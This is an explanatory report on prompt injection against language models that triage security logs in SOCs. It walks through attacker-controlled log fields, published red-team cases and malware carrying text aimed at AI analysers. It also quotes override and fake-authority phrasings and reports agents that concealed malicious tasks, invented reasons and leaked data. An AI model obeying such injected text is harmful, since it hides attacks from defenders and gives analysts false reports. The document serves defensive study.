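# Prompt injection and conflicting evidence in AI-driven security operations

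## How security sensor records become prompts for a language model

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, together with its systems, that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. Large companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure run their own or pay a provider. SOCs have begun using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read some records of network activity and judge whether they show an attack. Someone who sends a request to a web server also writes much of what the server logs about it, so the model may be reading text written by the person whose conduct it has to judge.

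A SOC gets its data from edge sensors. These are software or devices close to the monitored activity, such as on a web server, laptop, network gateway or camera, that record events and send them on. Most records end up in the SIEM (security information and event management), the central system that collects logs and raises an alert when they match a rule. Some sensors also raise their own alerts. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a yearly survey by the training organisation SANS Institute, 86% of respondents named alerts from endpoint security software (which runs on individual computers) as a trigger for a response, and 78% named automated SIEM alerts.

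Security analysts receive more alerts than they can investigate. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports upwards of 3,000 a day and says that in many organisations nearly half are never investigated. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports tens of thousands a day and cites false-alarm rates from 40% to 99%. The width of that range raises doubts about the figures. The highest comes from a qualitative study of analysts' views, the lower ones come from industry reports, and several of the paper's authors work for a security vendor. Nobody seems to dispute that there are too many alerts, though, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) links the resulting "alert fatigue" both to staff leaving and to real incidents being missed.

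Triage, the job of deciding which alerts to close and which to send to a human analyst, is therefore the obvious place for automation, and software has helped with it for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026 and sorts the work into filtering, triage, correlation and "generative augmentation". An analyst model is a language model that reads security records and returns a label, a summary or a recommendation. An analyst agent is an analyst model that can also call tools, such as log searches or commands that block an address.

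### From event to verdict

In a hypothetical case, a company's branch office runs a web server that customers use to look up their orders. A stranger asks the server for order number 17 "or any order for which 1 equals 1". The application pastes this text straight into its database query, and because the condition is always true, the database returns every order. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language applications use to query databases.

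Three sensors report on it. A web sensor on the server logs the request. A network detector, which inspects traffic entering the office, matches the request to a known attack pattern. An endpoint sensor, also on the server, records that the database program started a command shell two seconds later, something it never does in normal work. The web sensor's record looks like this, in JSON, a common text format made of named fields and their values:

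```
{
  "time": "2026-11-17T09:14:02Z",
  "sensor": "web-sensor-07",
  "host": "branch-web-01",
  "source_ip": "203.0.113.24",
  "path": "/orders",
  "query": "id=17 OR 1=1",
  "user_agent": "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64)",
  "status": 200,
  "bytes_sent": 4812077
}
```

The `user_agent` field contains the text a browser sends to identify itself. The status code 200 means that the request succeeded, and the response was 4.8 megabytes, far too large for a single order.

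When the record reaches the SIEM, a parser splits it into fields and renames them, so that records from different manufacturers line up. Correlation comes next: a rule notices that three records concern the same server within a few seconds and joins them into one alert. Enrichment then adds facts from elsewhere, such as what the server is for and whether anyone has complained about the source address. Finally a template pours all of this into a structured prompt, which is model input built from named fields. The branch-office prompt might read:

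```
Read the alert below and decide whether it shows an attack.
Answer in JSON with the fields "verdict" (escalate or close),
"confidence" (0 to 1) and "reason".

rule: possible SQL injection, public web server
asset: branch-web-01, holds customer orders, high value
address reputation: no earlier reports
web record: path=/orders, query="id=17 OR 1=1",
  user_agent="Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64)",
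  source_ip=203.0.113.24, status=200, bytes_sent=4812077
network detector: request matches SQL injection pattern
endpoint sensor: database service started a command shell, 09:14:04
```

Quite different parties determine the contents of this short text.

| Part of the prompt | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Instruction, answer format, rule name | The security team or its supplier |
| Asset description | The company's own inventory |
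| Address reputation | An outside intelligence service |
| `path`, `query`, `user_agent` | The attacker, character by character |
| `source_ip` | The attacker chooses the machine, the network supplies the number |
| `status`, `bytes_sent` | The web server, in reaction to the attacker's request |
| Network detector's finding | The detector's rules, applied to the attacker's traffic |
| Endpoint sensor's finding | The sensor, describing what the attack set off |

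A program reads the model's answer and acts on it. It puts the alert in the human analysts' queue if the answer is "escalate" and hides it from them if the answer is "close". Some pipelines also let the answer start containment, a response meant to stop the attack, such as isolating the server or blocking the address. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents a small prototype with nearly the same design. It adds asset and threat data to alerts, including SQL injection alerts, and a local model returns "escalate" or "close". The test used only six synthetic alerts, so it illustrates the design but provides little evidence about accuracy.

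The simplest arrangement is to put one alert in one prompt, but some evidence suggests this works badly. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* gave four language models an alert and a summary of network logs from an attack on a web server. According to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, no model recognised the attack in any run. The researchers then let the same models choose from a set of prepared log queries, add one of their own, search unstructured text and ask for another round of evidence before deciding. Detection of the malicious cases rose to 93% on average. The test covered only one scenario with a made-up alert, and the model best at catching attacks labelled every harmless case "uncertain", so a person would still have had to review them all. Still, the size of the improvement explains why newer systems search for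 evidence. In the benchmark behind *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), each system starts from a single alert and looks for its own evidence in a live SIEM.

Searching makes the model read more text. In tests by Wei and colleagues, *CORTEX*, which splits triage among several cooperating agents, used 23,600 tokens (short pieces of text) per alert, while a single agent with tools used 4,152. The false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. But each log line that a search returns can also contain text written by outsiders, so the more accurate system gives attackers more places to write.

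### Two published designs at the edge

*Think Fast* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts without a SIEM, running the first half of the process on a gateway that connects sensors and household devices to the internet. A small conventional classifier reduces the traffic to statistics, such as packet sizes and the time between packets, and computes an anomaly score, which is one minus the probability that the traffic is benign. The process continues only if the score exceeds a threshold. The gateway then collects five numbers (processor load, memory use, latency, energy consumption and the anomaly score) and divides each by a reference value, so that a processor load of 80% becomes 0.80 on any device.

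The gateway uses these to build a prompt of at most 1.2 kilobytes with three blocks: the numbers, a stock description of the attack type that the classifier predicted, and instructions on how to reason. A remote model returns an attack label, a confidence between 0 and 1, a severity (normal, warning or critical) and a recommended countermeasure. For password guessing, the recommendation might be to lock the account and require a second login factor. The gateway rejects answers with a confidence below 0.60 and forwards the others to analysts and automatic defences. Because the model generates the confidence score itself, a wrong answer with a high score still gets through. The gateway also computes a hash of the prompt, a short value that reveals changes made on the way to the model, but this doesn't protect against readings that an attacker has raised by sending traffic.

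*On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system designed to protect privacy by preventing images from leaving the device. A detector on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, finds people and objects in each frame and then discards the image. When the scene changes, a program writes a small JSON payload containing a timestamp and, for each event, three strings named `kind`, `label` and `detail`. In the published example, these are "person_entered", "person" and "1 person(s) entered the frame". A local model with 3.8 billion parameters turns the payload into a one- or two-sentence alert for a guard, under a fixed instruction to describe only what the JSON contains. If nothing needs attention, the model must answer "No alert.", and the program then suppresses the message and does not log it. The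 model's output therefore determines whether the guard receives an alert, as well as what the alert says. Each alert takes about 43 seconds to generate and the queue holds only two events, so the system silently drops further events during busy periods.

An outsider cannot write text into either of these prompts. A burglar can change the readings by walking past the camera, as can a flood of traffic at the gateway, but the words come from fixed lists or from the designers' program. The branch-office prompt is much more exposed, because `query` and `user_agent` hold whatever text the visitor entered. Most of what a SOC collects is more like the web log than the camera records, because file names, login names, email subjects and command lines are all free text.

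### Instructions and data in one stream

Software splits the whole prompt into a single sequence of tokens, and the language model uses all of them to produce its answer. The sequence includes both the security team's instruction and the attacker's `user_agent` value. It also includes the quotation marks and braces around that value. These make the model more likely to treat the enclosed text as something to examine, because they served that purpose in its training data, but no separate mechanism stops the model from obeying an instruction inside them. Developers can mark their own instructions and train models to give them priority. This makes the model more likely to follow those instructions over the attacker's, but both remain in the same sequence.

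The branch-office attacker is exploiting a weakness similar to SQL injection in databases. Applications can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a similar fix for language models, which "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he thinks a full fix may never come and defenders should work on limiting the damage.

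The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was a user typing into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that once an application fetches web pages, emails or documents and adds them to the prompt, anyone who can write such a document can also be the attacker. They showed this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed text hidden from the person viewing a web page, and they compared processing fetched text to running a stranger's program. In this attack, which they named indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in data that a model will later read, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. They listed emails read by an automated spam filter as one possible route, a use close to security work. A SOC is in some ways an easier target than a search assistant because it collects attackers'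 traces on purpose, while a malicious web page works only if a model happens to retrieve it.

An injected instruction is only one of the things that could go wrong with the branch-office alert. In that version, the `user_agent` field holds a sentence addressed to the model, telling it to close the case. But the attacker could also fill the field with the name of a security-testing firm and a reference to a scheduled test. This would be a cover story, a false but plausible explanation with no instruction in it, and a model that believed it would be making the mistake a hurried human might make. Or the attacker could leave the wording alone and disguise the request so that the network detector finds no match, while the web sensor still records an attack. The model would then hold conflicting evidence, records or detector outputs about one event that cannot all be right. (Conflicts arise without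 any attacker too, for instance when one sensor runs an outdated rule.)

A defence against one of these attacks may be useless against another. A filter that looks for commands can find one in the injected instruction but not in the cover story, which an honest tester might send word for word. With the disguised request, there may be no suspicious sentence anywhere, only conflicting evidence that the model has to resolve.

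### Three domains of trust

Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, divide the pipeline into three domains. Telemetry (raw logs from computers and network devices) and external threat-intelligence feeds are untrusted. The SIEM is semi-trusted because the organisation runs it but outsiders supply much of its content. The model is "trusted but vulnerable". "Trusted" is best read as describing the authority the organisation gives the model's output, not whether the output deserves that authority.

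The attacker's text crosses one boundary when the web record enters the SIEM and another when a template copies it into the prompt. Gazani and colleagues regard the second, from SIEM to model, as the most critical. A SIEM has good reasons to pass the text on unchanged, because investigators may need the exact wording later. SOCs produce too many log lines for a model to read them all, so in the simple arrangement it gets only those that set off a rule. The attacker therefore has to trigger an alert to get text to the model, and the database attack does that by itself. With an analyst agent, the text can also reach the model from an old log entry that triggered no alert, if one of the agent's searches returns it.

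The address reputation in the branch-office prompt arrives by a different route. Public threat feeds often accept contributions from anyone, and Gazani and colleagues describe an attacker who submits an address to such a feed with instructions in its description field. The instructions sit unused until an unrelated alert makes the SIEM look up the address.

### How far deployment has gone

Good numbers on analyst models are hard to find. The SANS survey, which had 444 respondents and vendor sponsorship, asked about "AI or ML" tools, and Crowley reports that 79% use them. For 36%, they are a defined part of SOC operations, while 43% use them outside any defined workflow. The question also covers older machine-learning detectors, so the share of SOCs in which a language model reads alerts must be lower than 79%, perhaps much lower. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product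 without customising it, so those teams may never have seen the template that turns their logs into prompts.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, most of them in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. The popular uses of language models were writing reports and summarising threat intelligence. For triage, a majority preferred a model that assists to one that decides. An analyst who had experimented with triage found the models too generic for customers' systems, and a SOC manager described one that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. But the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already had a language model triaging "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Practice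 has probably moved towards automation since the earliest interviews, which are almost two years old, because many participants described strong commercial pressure to adopt the technology. Many participants also brought up attacks on the models, although the researchers had left prompt injection off the list of risks they presented.

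## What an attacker can make a sensor report

The branch-office attacker needed only one web request, and no login, to put text of their choosing into the `path`, `query` and `user_agent` fields. Most published attacks on models that read logs need no more access than that. An attacker who already controls a computer can write in more places, and one who controls a sensor can falsify anything it reports.

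| Access the attacker has | What they can change | What defenders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Can reach a public service, no account | Wording of web addresses, user agents, attempted usernames and domain names | The exact text, if someone opens the full record |
| Account or foothold on one computer | Also command lines and the names of files, scheduled tasks and storage objects | The exact text, usually with the account that produced it |
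| Can send traffic or move in front of a sensor | Which sensors fire, how often, and how complete their records are | The activity but not its purpose, and below a threshold perhaps no alert |
| Control of a sensor | Every field, including numbers and times, or whether a record exists at all | Often nothing in the record itself, though another sensor may contradict it |
| Control of the link to the SIEM | Which records arrive and when, and their content if nothing protects it | Gaps, delays, or a mismatch with the sensor's own copy |
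| Can contribute to a threat-intelligence feed | The reputation and description of an address | The feed entry, which probably nobody reads until an alert calls it up |

### Text that an honest sensor copies

A web sensor that works perfectly still reports whatever the visitor typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists user agents, web addresses, payloads and DNS queries among the fields that attackers control. A DNS query is a computer's request for a domain name's internet address, so anyone who can make a computer look up a name can put that name in the DNS log. Attackers can also insert text through failed logins, because the log keeps the attempted username even when no such account exists.

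*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, first published by the security company LevelBlue in September 2025, describes a LevelBlue consultant's tests of this on three kinds of log. Each test used a different unnamed model, set up to summarise logs for a SOC. In the web log, the user agent ended with a request to replace the source address in the summary and not to mention the change, and the model complied. The same request also worked in the web address and in the username of a failed login over SSH, a common way to log in to a server remotely.

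The third log recorded a failed Windows login and contained an injected instruction to replace the attacking computer's name with that of a payroll workstation. The model's summary named the payroll workstation and recommended reviewing its supposed address, which could keep analysts busy while the real attack continued elsewhere. The post shows one answer per injection, so it proves that the attack is possible but gives no success rate. The original log entries stayed intact, so an analyst who opened one would have found both the true address and the injected instruction.

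Blocking a malicious request may not keep its text away from the model, because firewalls often log what they block. Researchers used this in "GhostJacking", an attack they demonstrated at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026), they planted text in data held by Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. Cloudflare correctly blocked the request, but an agent with permission to act read the log entry afterwards. All the tests took place in a laboratory.

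An attacker with a foothold on a computer can also write to the records that investigators collect from it. *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, demonstrated this against an agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool that gathers forensic evidence from an organisation's computers. The attacker created a scheduled task named "WindowsUpdates" and hid an instruction in its arguments. When an analyst asked whether anything suspicious was running on a schedule, the agent fetched the task list, read the instruction and answered that it had found no threat. In another version of the attack, the agent called a genuine Microsoft Edge update task suspicious and made up reasons. The success rate for hiding the malicious task ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how the analyst worded the question.

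Attackers can also insert text into command lines. Nakajima cites a report by the security company Sygnia, whose researchers manipulated AI summaries by adding comments to a command in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language. The computer ignores comments when it runs the command, but they remain in the log.

### Why a strict schema lets the text through

A security team might try to stop all this with a strict JSON schema, a machine-readable description of which fields a record must have and what values each may hold. Part of the schema for the branch-office record could read:

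```
"status":     { "type": "integer", "minimum": 100, "maximum": 599 },
"source_ip":  { "type": "string", "format": "ipv4" },
"user_agent": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 300 }
```

The schema keeps prose out of `status` and `source_ip`, because a sentence is neither a number between 100 and 599 nor a valid IP address. But a sentence in `user_agent` telling the model to close the case is a string of fewer than 300 characters, so the record is valid. The schema constrains the record's format, but it can't restrict what a string means to a reader.

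If the team accepted only user-agent strings that resemble known browsers, it could reject legitimate ones, which vary a lot, and still miss an injected request. In the web-log test, LevelBlue added its request to the end of an ordinary Chrome string. Rejecting odd records could also throw away the best evidence of an attack. If the SIEM discarded every record with an unfamiliar browser name, the branch-office attacker could get the web log discarded by making up a browser name.

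Some attacks target the structure. In Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), researchers began their text with a quotation mark and closing braces, so that the user-agent field seemed to end and the instruction seemed to stand outside the log entry. Nakajima used the same trick in the scheduled task. A program that writes JSON correctly puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a value, and a parser then treats everything up to the real end as one string. A language model may not, so careful escaping protects the programs in the pipeline better than it protects the model. An attack can also work without this trick, as in LevelBlue's three log tests, where the text never left its field.

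### Making sensors fire, miss or leave something out

Attackers can shape records without writing any of the text in them. Guessing passwords on the branch server will set off alerts whenever the attacker chooses, for instance while an accomplice copies the order database. Enough of these alerts will delay the response to an alert about the copying, and an agent that investigates them together may mistake the password guessing for the main attack.

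A slow attack has the opposite effect. The household gateway described earlier calls its model only when the anomaly score exceeds a threshold, so an attacker who spreads the guesses over a week may never trigger it. Flooding works best against systems with little capacity. The privacy-protecting camera drops events when it is busy, so an accomplice who repeatedly walked in and out of the frame could probably make it miss a burglary. Little is known about how analyst models handle floods and slow attacks, because published demonstrations have focused on injected text.

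An attacker may also be able to put more text in a field than its documented limit allows. Microsoft's documentation gave a 20-character limit for Windows usernames, but when LevelBlue sent a 120-character username and a 120-character domain, Windows logged all 240 characters. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that very long inputs make injection more effective because they can push the operator's instructions out of the part of the prompt that the model uses well, and because models tend to give extra weight to text near the end.

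Cutting long fields removes this advantage but gives the attacker another. Suppose the web sensor kept only the first 200 characters of `query`. The attacker could put 200 harmless characters before the condition "1 equals 1", and the web log would then show only a long, harmless-looking order lookup. The network detector, which inspects the whole request, would still report SQL injection. Both sensors would be working as designed, and the model would have to choose between their reports without seeing the text that explains the difference.

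### Control of sensors, links and enrichment

An attacker with administrator rights on the branch server can stop the web sensor or make it report that the request failed and returned 512 bytes, so they no longer need to hide a message in a text field. The schema accepts both values. The endpoint sensor runs on the same server, so the attacker may be able to stop or falsify it too, in which case agreement between the two sensors is weak evidence. Only the network detector, which runs elsewhere, is beyond the attacker's control. Signed records help protect against changes on the way to the SIEM, but a sensor under the attacker's control would sign false values too.

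Someone who controls only the link to the SIEM can withhold or delay records. The correlation rule joins records that concern the same server within a few seconds, so a one-minute delay might leave the command shell on the branch server in a separate alert, or in none. This depends on whether the rule uses the time of the event or the time of arrival. Zhang and colleagues classify tampering with telemetry as a form of "live data poisoning", along with the intake of poisoned content from outside.

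Threat-intelligence feeds are one source of such content. An attacker who can submit entries to a public feed doesn't need to break into anything to plant a false one. They might describe 203.0.113.24 as the address of a well-known research scanner, or report the address of a company's supplier as malicious so that the company blocks it.

Enrichment can even feed the model data from the attacker's own machine. In a second scenario, Nakajima had the agent investigate suspicious connections from the compromised computer. During enrichment, a tool queried the remote server, which belonged to the attacker, and the headers of its reply contained an instruction to report no threat. In a Microsoft scenario about invoices rather than security alerts, an attacker runs the enrichment service. The service returns a plausible answer while collecting financial records that the agent sent with its query,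 and the analyst sees nothing unusual.

### Decoys, cameras and microphones

Security teams sometimes set up decoys, such as servers, accounts or storage areas with no real use, so that anyone who touches one is probably an intruder. Decoys produce few alerts, and most of those alerts are genuine, which makes them attractive input for an analyst agent. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that combines a decoy on Amazon's cloud storage with an agent. When someone touches the decoy, the agent works out what the visitor did and writes an incident report.

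An agent that reads a decoy's logs is exposed to injected text. An intruder who suspects a trap can upload a file whose name is a sentence, expecting a defender or a defender's model to read it. Making the decoy read-only solves only part of the problem, because the log also records the file names that visitors request. The agent's report could then repeat the intruder's version of events or contain invented evidence, and readers would be inclined to trust it because decoy alerts are usually right.

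Manivannan and Alharthi separate the fields that the cloud provider fills in from those that the visitor supplies. Their system groups events into sessions by identity, credential, source address and resource, all of which the provider fills in, so a file's name can't change which events are grouped together. File names and user agents still reach the model. Manivannan and Alharthi call it a precondition for real use that the system shorten, escape and mark this text before the model reads it, but their prototype doesn't do this yet. The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten test intrusions, but those tests covered activities such as listing, downloading and deleting files, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a hostile file name.

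Words in the physical world can also reach a model. The camera system described earlier avoids this because its detector reports only fixed labels such as "person". A system that gives a model the picture itself, or text extracted from it, would also pass on the words on a sign, a T-shirt or a note on a parcel. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack using a harmless-looking image of a privacy policy. The image contains inconspicuous text, which software extracts and passes on as instructions. The method does not require the image to be a document, but a burglar would have to make the text large and sharp enough for the camera to capture legibly.

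Microphones raise the same problem with speech. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* that picking up speech does not establish who spoke, whether they were addressing the device or whether they had the authority to instruct it. An attacker might be able to issue commands through a loudspeaker outside a window. Many voice systems first convert speech into a transcript, which leaves out information about the speaker, so a model that reads only the transcript has less evidence of who spoke than a guard who hears the voice.

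### Text that waits for a query

An attacker can plant injected text before the attack, in a threat feed or a log entry, where it stays until a lookup or search retrieves it. The attacker can often choose when that happens. If a feed entry concerns an address they control, attacking from that address will make the SIEM fetch the text. An investigator who then searches that day's logs for the source of the injection will not find it, because the text was planted earlier.

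Some agents also keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions, which they consult in later ones. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies how an outsider can plant a false note there. For the attack to work, the agent must read a document containing the attacker's text and store the false note, a later question must cause the system to retrieve the note, and the model must then act on it. By then the original document is no longer in the prompt, so a filter that checks only the current input for suspicious documents won't find it.

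Memory systems commonly retrieve notes by similarity. They convert the question and each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore had a language model reword each false note to bring it closer, on average, to a set of questions they expected users to ask. This may be easier in a SOC, because an attacker can predict many of the questions. An agent investigating an alert about 203.0.113.24 will almost certainly look for earlier notes on that address, and a note saying that it belongs to the company's security tester would match the search very well.

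The tests covered general-purpose assistants, not security agents, and models differed widely in what they stored. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false notes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to steer its actions. An agent without permanent memory avoids this attack, but it has to relearn each customer's routine activity, such as nightly backups.

### Flaws in real products

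Google was among the first vendors to fix a prompt injection delivered through logs. Tenable sent a request with a prompt injection in its user agent field to a program on Google Cloud. Then, acting as the victim, it asked Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers, to explain the log entry. The assistant included the attacker's phishing link in its summary. The screen showed only the beginning of the prompt unless the user clicked for more, so the user could miss injected text that the model had read. An attacker needed no account and could have sent the same request to large numbers of Google Cloud services, hoping that someone would ask the assistant about their logs.

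Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw reported to Google on December 19, 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later, paid a reward in February and announced a fix on March 5, 2025. The fix stopped the assistant from displaying clickable links in log summaries. This made phishing harder, but by itself it would not stop a summary from leaving out an attack or giving a false address.

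Microsoft's security response centre decided that the issue with the Windows login fields did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, published in 2026, names Microsoft as the vendor that the original post left unnamed. There is a case for the decision, since Windows had only recorded what it received and the report concerned the length of two fields. But enforcing the documented limit of 20 characters would have prevented this particular injection, probably with little effort.

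OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's own computer, had a similar flaw. It isn't a security product, but users ask it to read its own logs when something goes wrong. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that anyone who could reach the assistant over the network could put almost 14,800 characters of header text into those logs without logging in. The researchers did not manage to exploit this reliably. When they asked their agent to debug itself, it read the injected text and warned them of a possible attack. GitHub's advisory of February 17, *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), lists versions before 2026.2.13 as vulnerable. The maintainers patched the flaw quickly. Underhill's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (2026) reports that they considered the impact limited for anyone who doesn't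 feed logs to a model or other automation. That is true, but security teams that use analyst models feed logs to them by design.

The most disputed case is GrafanaGhost, which the security company Noma disclosed in April 2026. It targets the AI assistant in Grafana, a widely used program for displaying monitoring data. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, the attacker put instructions in a web address that ended up in the logs, and a keyword stopped the model from refusing them. After a faulty check accepted the address of the attacker's server as safe, the assistant tried to load an image from that server and included private data in the request.

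Noma said that the attack needed no user interaction. Grafana Labs fixed the flaw but disputed this description. Its security chief told CyberScoop that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned about them. SecurityWeek reports that the attack starts when a user interacts with a log entry, which is hard to reconcile with Noma's claim. It remains unclear how easily an attacker could have exploited the flaw.

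### What attackers have tried

Attackers have begun writing text for AI systems that analyse malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program called Skynet that someone uploaded to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, in early June 2025. The program contained a clumsy paragraph telling the reader to forget all previous instructions, act as a calculator and respond "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The researchers tried it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The rest of the program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the text.

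A year later the attempts were more careful. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses working spyware for Apple computers that steals browser data and passwords and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to attackers aligned with North Korea. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, memory shortages and repeated failures, surrounded by markers that imitate the template of an AI analysis pipeline. Skynet's author had asked for a clean verdict, but this text appears intended to make the model abandon the analysis. If a pipeline treats an unfinished analysis as harmless, the attacker gets much the same result. SentinelLABS did not test the file against such a pipeline, so it may be that only the attackers know whether it works.

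The same analysis mentions that malicious code from the Hades campaign, which spread through software packages, opened with a fake injection to confuse AI analysis. It also mentions that leaked code from another campaign, Shai-Hulud, contained a string meant to stop Claude Code from examining it. Outside malware, Microsoft found companies planting text in assistants' memories for marketing. Its researchers counted more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

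These malware authors put their text in files that they expected defenders to analyse, not in web logs or login names. The public evidence for log injection against a SOC still comes from researchers, and Grafana Labs says it has no evidence that anyone exploited its flaw. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be for most attacks, because an injection that causes a model to close an alert also gives the SOC one fewer reason to look at the log entry that contains it.

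## Instructions hidden in log fields

An attacker can insert a sentence into the branch-office prompt with one web request. Getting the model to act on it is harder and depends heavily on the wording, of which Pandey and Bhujang compared four kinds. Their attacker can send traffic to public services and suspects that a language model will read the logs, but has never seen the prompt template. The model has no tools in these tests, so the attacker can only change what the model writes about the attack.

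### Four kinds of injected text

A direct override is a command to the model to ignore its previous instructions and label the event benign. The command is undisguised and works only if the model treats log text like the operator's instructions. Researchers have studied this wording since 2022, and developers have probably trained their models to resist it.

In a false authority attack, the injected text leaves the operator's instructions in place and adds a decision from someone who seems entitled to make it. One published example is a note from "[SOC ADMIN]" stating that the entry is whitelisted. The model can't check who wrote the note. Administrators exempt backup jobs and approved scanners from alerts, so real SOC data may also contain legitimate notes like this, and a model that ignored them all would raise more false alarms.

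An attacker using imitated structure copies the format of the prompt, as Tenable's researchers did with closing braces. The injected text contains a fake closing tag, followed by a line giving "benign" as the final classification. The model has learned from its training data that text after a closing tag is no longer part of the tagged material, so it may mistake the forged line for an analyst's conclusion. The copy doesn't have to match the template exactly, so the attacker can guess the format.

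Attackers can also disguise an instruction as encoded data, usually to get it past a keyword filter in the hope that the model will decode it. Pandey and Bhujang tested a weaker version, in which they put the word "base64", the name of a common encoding, before an instruction in plain English. It failed in every test, but this is little evidence of how actually encoded instructions would perform.

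### Results with gpt-4o-mini

Pandey and Bhujang generated synthetic logs of six kinds of malicious activity, including SQL injection, password attacks and DNS tunnelling, which smuggles data out through domain-name lookups. Each test condition had 120 malicious and 80 benign logs. The researchers appended one injected text to a randomly chosen field in each malicious log and left the benign logs unchanged. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response.

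They repeated this with four versions of the pipeline. The undefended version gave the model the fields as plain text. The second wrapped each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model saw them. The constrained version kept the tags and the warning, dropped the filter, and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations. Four versions, four kinds of text and three tasks made 48 conditions.

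An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious log benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. An attack on a summary succeeded if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the malicious activity or concluded that the activity was benign.

Direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled benign, even without defences. They corrupted at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. The other two kinds of text did much better:

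| Injected text and task | No defence | Marked fields | Keyword filter | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitated structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

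The overrides and the fake encoding serve as an accidental control. The model labelled none of those logs benign, so it could evidently recognise the attacks. The 68% for false authority must therefore be due to the forged notes.

Marking the fields worked well against forged notes when the model only had to give a label, but it barely helped with summaries. It did nothing to protect labels from attacks that imitated structure, which isn't very surprising because those attacks forge one of the tags the defence relies on.

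False authority flipped 33% of labels under constrained output, compared with 15% under the simpler defence, even though both used the same marked fields. The 95% margins are about 7 to 9 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has fewer possible answers, its deference to the forged role tips more decisions towards "benign". A fixed list of answers stops an attacker from dictating the wording, but the attacker can still get the model to choose "benign".

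The average success rate over all attacks and tasks fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with constrained output, the strongest defence. This average includes the two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, which an attacker would soon stop using. In the table, the success rate for false authority and imitated structure alone fell from about half to just under a quarter.

The test was also narrower than a real investigation because the model judged each log by itself, which probably favoured the attacker. The branch-office prompt adds findings from the network detector and the endpoint sensor, and a forged note in `user_agent` would have to outweigh both.

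### Why summaries fail more often than labels

When labelling a log, the model has few answers to choose from. If the log contains an obvious database attack, the attacker has to push the answer all the way from "malicious" to "benign". Partial shifts were rare, and in every labelling condition the model downgraded fewer than 8% of the malicious logs to something milder. When writing a summary, the model also has to choose which facts to mention, how much weight to give them and how to express doubt, and the attacker gains something if any of these choices goes wrong. Part of the gap between the two tasks therefore comes from the scoring, which gave summaries more ways to fail.

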